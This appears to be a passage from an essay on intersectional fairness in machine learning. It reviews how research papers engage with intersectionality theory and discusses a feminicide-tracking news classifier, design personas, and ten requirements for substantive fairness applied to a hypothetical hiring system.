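Ovalle and colleagues chose papers much as a newcomer to the field might. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", took 75 relevant results and kept 30 published in AI conferences, journals or books. The 30 include "Gender Shades", Kong's 2022 article, and the formal definitions by Foulds, Ghosh, Molina and their colleagues.

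The reviewers wrote three or four questions for each of Collins and Bilge's six themes. A paper engaged with a theme if it answered at least one of the questions, explicitly or by implication:

| Theme | Papers that met at least one question | The easiest way to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 29 (97%) | Consider combinations of social categories |
| Social inequality | 25 (83%) | Acknowledge what the work implies for inequality |
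| Social justice | 25 (83%) | Give social justice as a motive |
| Relationality | 18 (60%) | Discuss how groups or structures are related |
| Social context | 17 (57%) | Name the authors' own social context |
| Power | 16 (53%) | Mention power |

These criteria are easy to meet. Any paper that compares Black women with white men qualifies for complexity, so the 97% mostly confirms that the search worked. A paper could qualify for power just by using the word "power", and nearly half did not use it.

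When the reviewers required answers to three or more questions, relationality fell from 60% of papers (18) to 7% (2). Complexity fell furthest, apparently from 97% to 20%. Relationality fell partly because it has only three questions, so a paper had to meet all of them, including one about whether the authors comment on how their own identities shape their work. Authors could analyse the relations between groups very well without doing so.

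Papers that cited intersectionality scholarship engaged with some themes more often. Of the 22 that cited it, 14 (64%) engaged with power, compared with 2 of the 8 (25%) that did not. For inequality, the shares were 91% and 62%. Reading the theory may prompt researchers to discuss power, or researchers who already care about power may be more likely to read it. The sample is also small, and if citing made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as either of these about one time in ten.

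Ovalle and colleagues report that no engineering papers engaged with power, relationality, context or inequality, but this result seems to rest on a single paper about software for checking datasets. Of the 11 papers their list marks as engineering, 10 also belong to another type, and at least two of those 10 mention power.

The examples they quote are better evidence than the percentages, because readers can check them. One team created an "intersectional" variable by joining the columns for ethnicity and marital status. Another described intersectionality citing only "Gender Shades", which compares subgroups but does not set out the theory. Several took their attributes or thresholds from anti-discrimination law, which Crenshaw criticised for failing Black women. Researchers who did discuss power often wrote as if the software exercised it, and left out the people who had chosen its data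 and purpose.

Three annotators read 11 of the papers and agreed on about five of the six themes per paper. The other 19 papers each had at least one reader, and some may have had only one. The search would miss work that uses other terms for machine learning. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 30 would leave the 53% figure for power uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The text describes two papers as citing no relevant scholarship, but the table lists both as citing it.

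A researcher can understand intersectionality and still receive a low score. Ovalle and colleagues count Kong's article among those that fail to state their social context, though it criticizes the subgroup definition at length. They write that their questions are not a checklist for deciding who has "truly" engaged with the theory. They also consider comparisons of subgroups helpful, as long as researchers use them to investigate the structures behind the gaps.

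### Social scientists have the same trouble

Researchers outside computer science also leave out parts of intersectional theory. In *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, Greta Bauer and colleagues (2021) systematically reviewed 707 articles published between 1989 and mid-2020, mostly in fields such as psychology, sociology and medicine. Among the articles that applied intersectionality to data, 26.9% did not define it, and 17.5% included categories that did not reflect social power. Most researchers used simple methods, such as regression with interaction terms or separate analyses for each group, and often misapplied or misinterpreted them.

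The two reviews asked different questions, so comparing their percentages cannot establish whether computing is worse. But the problem seems to arise wherever people turn the theory into variables. Few writers in women's studies journals defined mutual constitution, so the problem also occurs among people who do not work with numbers.

A larger search of the fairness literature is consistent with the review of 30 papers. In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) started with all 268 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, up to 2023, that mentioned intersectionality anywhere in the text. After reading titles and abstracts and discussing the doubtful cases, they judged that 63 papers, just under a quarter, took up the broader theory. Some of the other 205 may have mentioned the word only once, so these figures don't show how often researchers tried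 to apply the theory and failed.

Ovalle and colleagues partly blame academic incentives. Conferences reward methods that treat fairness as a quantity to optimise, and a short paper leaves little room for history. They admit that they faced the same pressure and quantified their own criticism in order to publish it.

### Recording killings that governments do not count

The best-documented attempt at another approach is a project on feminicide, the gender-related killing of women. Its researchers prefer this word to "femicide", partly because it draws attention to the state's role in letting the killings continue. Official figures are often scarce or disputed, so activists across the Americas compile their own from news reports, copying the details of each death into a spreadsheet.

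Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, designed datasets and models with activists who collect data on feminicide. The activists helped decide what to build and which deaths to count as feminicide. The project used data feminism, a framework that draws on intersectional feminism and that Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) have since applied to AI.

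In a companion paper, Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, describe the system that resulted:

1. Each day, software searches news services for articles that match the keywords and region a group has chosen.
2. A classifier scores each article for relevance and normally drops those that score below 0.75.
3. The software groups articles that seem to describe the same killing, because activists found it exhausting to read about one death over and over.
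4. The group receives an email that lists the results.

By the time of that paper, 26 groups had set up projects. The search for Women Count USA matched about 15,000 articles a day, and the classifier kept 0.94% of them, or roughly 140. For Mumalá, a group in Argentina, it kept 9% of about 800, or roughly 70. Both groups said they regularly discovered new cases this way. The founder of Women Count USA reported finding 38 cases in one week, from sources she had never seen.

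The first English model worked well for activists who recorded every feminicide, but much less well for American groups that tracked killings of Black women, Indigenous women or trans people. Journalists report these deaths less often, and when they do, they often omit the victim's race or Indigenous identity, or misgender her. A standard subgroup audit would have struggled to find this problem because the articles lacked the information needed to sort them into subgroups. The researchers found it because the American groups were using the system.

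They responded by training models for particular kinds of killing. To find women killed by police, for example, they trained one model on all the articles to recognise police violence and a second on only the police violence articles to identify feminicides. The second model therefore did not have to learn to distinguish police shootings from murders at home. In early tests, the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant articles than the general one.

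Even with better models, the system could not read Black and Indigenous news outlets that publish only on Facebook, by text message or as PDF files. One of the news services it relied on also failed for more than three months in late 2021 and early 2022. Use of the system dropped, and activists who had built their routine around the university's software had no control over the repair.

The team has since worked with five human rights organisations in Brazil and begun designing tools with Femicide Count Kenya, according to Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation that gave the project an honorary mention. A related study, *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), describes workshops in which participants labelled news stories in several languages. The researchers wanted to find out whether AI could help journalists report feminicide more responsibly.

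This is a favourable case for the theory because there were already activists who knew the subject better than the engineers and shared their aims. A company that buys hiring software may want quick decisions at low cost, and its applicants have no organisation to speak for them. The project shows that people can build useful models this way, but it gives little evidence about whether an employer would do so.

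### Workshops and imagined people

Goda Klumbytė, Claude Draude and Alex Taylor (2022) used the theory at an earlier stage, in design workshops held in 2021. Their paper *Critical Tools for Machine Learning* describes how participants used concepts from feminist and Black studies to rethink machine learning systems. One concept was situated knowledge, the idea that people always know the world from some position in it. Another was critical fabulation, the historian Saidiya Hartman's term for telling stories about people left out of the archives.

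The exercises produced questions and designs, but no working product. Vethman and colleagues report that participants redefined accountability in terms of who is able to respond when something goes wrong. For example, an airport may be formally accountable for a scanner that flags transgender travellers, but the officer on duty cannot change the software. Vethman's team also took from the workshops the idea of writing a short story about who uses a planned system, which can reveal people the designers forgot.

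*Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”* (Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten, 2024) proposes a more structured use of imagination through personas, a tool from software design in which designers invent a user with goals, habits and circumstances. Its example is Lea, taken from earlier work on an e-learning platform for women in technology. She is an ambitious mother of two whose husband works part-time, and she is annoyed by gender stereotypes, which makes her quite different from the person the label "woman with children" would suggest.

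A team testing hiring software might write a persona for a Black woman who spent six years caring for her father and now wants to return to nursing management. They could follow her application through each step and notice that the form rejects a gap of more than five years. The team would find the same rule in a table only if enough people like her had applied. But they could not learn from the persona how many applicants the rule affects.

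Decker and colleagues propose developing personas with the people concerned and including personas of privileged people. They had not yet built or tested any for a fairness assessment. They warn that personas can repeat stereotypes and give designers a false sense of understanding. A team that invented the nurse without talking to any carers could easily make both mistakes. They also warn that good personas are expensive because people's needs differ from one setting to another.

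### What practitioners made of the advice

Vethman and colleagues extracted 206 recommendations from the 63 papers they reviewed and sorted them into five themes. The themes are that AI experts should insist on working with other disciplines, reflect on their own position in society, share control with affected communities, analyse power and social context, and question what their data and metrics can do. The last theme includes a "zero question" about whether AI is suitable for the problem at all.

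Some of the advice is specific, such as paying communities for their time and giving people a safe way to complain. One reviewed study proposed collective, anonymous complaints for borrowers in India who might be ashamed or put at a disadvantage if they complained alone. An ordinary appeals form would have helped few of these borrowers, even though it would have met a formal requirement.

The researchers then discussed draft recommendations with 27 people at a Dutch research institute, including data scientists, managers and a human rights lawyer. The participants found the advice useful for explaining to funders why community involvement matters, but they described two obstacles. Funding sometimes required an AI solution, so nobody was free to ask the zero question. Many also feared doing the work badly. They were used to knowing the tasks in advance, ideally with a checklist, and one asked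 how anyone could check all the possible intersections.

The participants were sympathetic volunteers from one institute, and no affected community reviewed the recommendations. If even these volunteers hesitated, a team with a deadline and no interest in the subject would probably do less.

### Ten requirements and one hiring system

The most detailed guidance comes from Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*. They call subgroup metrics "formal" fairness and set out ten desiderata, or minimal requirements, for a "substantive" kind that also deals with the social conditions around a system. In shortened form, these are:

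| Group | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about knowledge | 1. Question whether the decision process is neutral<br>2. State the team's own social position<br>3. Name oppression precisely instead of calling it "bias" |
| Protected subgroups | 4. Question what the categories mean<br>5. Do not rank forms of oppression |
| The system in society | 6. Map who holds power<br>7. Expect small changes to affect groups differently<br>8. Match the system's purpose to its context and effects<br>9. Examine privilege as well as disadvantage |
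| Potential for change | 10. Look for ways to use the system for justice |

Suppose a chain of care homes wants software to rank applicants for manager posts. The developers train a model on ten years of CVs and count past applicants as successful if their supervisors later rated them highly. An auditor finds that the model selects 20% of applicants in every subgroup defined by race and sex, so it satisfies subgroup parity. A team that followed the ten requirements would still investigate further.

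A team using intersectional theory to design a hiring system for care assistants would begin with what the CVs and ratings leave out. Mirsch and colleagues suggest that some Black women do not apply for jobs because they expect employers to doubt their competence. Others have learned to handle conflict, or have cared for relatives, without thinking of these as professional skills. The team would interview care assistants who had never applied, and publish a statement of who designed the system and whose experience was missing. If supervisors had underrated Black women, its report would describe racism and sexism in staff appraisals. Calling the problem "biased data" could lead people to reweight the records instead of changing how supervisors rate staff.

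The team would then look for differences within each category. A single yes-or-no column for disability combines people with very different needs. Suppose the application includes a timed online test, and the model selects 30% of 50 applicants with mobility impairments and 10% of 50 neurodivergent applicants. The combined rate is 20%, the same as for everyone else, so the disability column would show no gap. The team would ask applicants how they describe themselves, and would not focus on gender just because it has the largest samples.

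A project built on intersectional theory would next establish who chose the software, who owns the data and who can overturn a decision. It would also follow people for several years after the decision, because groups selected at equal rates can still have unequal outcomes. Mirsch and colleagues cite a labour market programme that allocated its places fairly by the criteria applied. Unemployment did not improve, because the model had underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment.

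To examine privilege, the team could check whom the model overrates as well as whom it wrongly rejects. If a reference from a current manager raises an applicant's score, the team could remove that feature and see whose ranking falls. Under the tenth requirement, the team would use the data for another purpose, such as finding the homes where night staff almost never become managers.

The team might also advise the company not to use the model. Mirsch and colleagues consider this necessary when the foreseeable harm comes mainly from social conditions that the system cannot fix, or when reducing the harm would take more resources than the project has. If the ratings reflect racist appraisals and the manager posts require hours that no one with young children can work, adjusting the model's selection rates will not change the appraisals or the hours. The company could revise its appraisals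 and shifts first.

But the company will still hire managers if it rejects the software. The supervisors whose ratings spoiled the training data might then choose them, with no record for an auditor to check. A fair decision has to compare the model with whatever would replace it. The requirement to consider non-technical alternatives encourages this comparison, but the team would also need evidence about those alternatives.

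### Cost, scale and the missing pass mark

Mirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements are often complex and costly, and they call for studies of whether organisations can carry them out. Unlike a subgroup audit, which needs only a spreadsheet, the care-home project would need interviewers, payment for participants and several years of follow-up.

Scale is a harder problem, because the approach is meant to attend to context. The feminicide researchers could adapt models for a few dozen groups, but a firm that sells hiring software to thousands of employers cannot hold workshops at each one, and what it learns from care assistants may not apply to warehouse staff. It could still avoid some of this work by studying one occupation thoroughly and sharing the results with every client in that field.

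Mirsch and colleagues also set no standard that a project must meet. They deliberately avoid a fixed checklist because they think one would reduce intersectionality to another formality. But a company could then hold a workshop, publish a statement about its designers and change nothing, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that it had failed. New York's impact ratios have many faults, but reporting a ratio of 0.5 would at least embarrass a company. A regulator could demand evidence of particular steps, such as a record of who had the power to stop the project and what they decided. That would be easier to enforce than a general duty to consider power, although it would amount to a partial checklist.

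The fifth requirement is also hard to meet on a limited budget. A team that can afford to interview only three groups must set priorities, even if it refuses to rank forms of oppression. Mirsch and colleagues would begin with the people whom institutions most often silence, without claiming that their oppression is more fundamental than anyone else's. This is a reasonable way to choose, but it still ranks groups when deciding how to spend money, and the groups left out are entitled to an explanation.

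### From reported practice to results

There is little evidence that these methods improve outcomes. The feminicide researchers have users' reports and early tests of relevance, while the personas and the ten requirements were still proposals when published. The sources also overlap. Wegner and Leicht-Scholten helped write both the persona proposal and the ten requirements, which recommend personas. The 63 papers behind the Dutch recommendations include the feminicide project and the design workshops, so the agreement among these sources on participation does not independently confirm that it works.

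Reviews of the literature show what researchers write, which may differ from what they do. A team might consult a community for months and then cut the description of that work to meet a page limit. Another might open its paper with a paragraph on power and then run an ordinary subgroup test, as Ovalle and colleagues found in several papers. A reader could not learn from either kind of paper whether anyone affected by the system was better off.

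Case reports describe practice more directly, but the people who built the system usually write them, and failed projects are less likely to be published. The reports are good evidence that something is possible, and of obstacles that nobody predicted, such as news outlets that publish only as PDFs. They rarely include a comparison. When activists find 38 new cases in a week, their usual searches might have found some of those cases anyway.

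Researchers could test this with little extra work. If 20 groups were waiting for the email alerts, the team could randomly choose ten to receive them first, then compare the number of new cases and the hours of reading in each set. With so few groups, only a large difference would be clear. An employer could run a similar test by having one team of auditors review a hiring tool using only subgroup rates, while another team also interviewed rejected applicants. It could then record which faults each team found and, a year later, how many of them the company had fixed.
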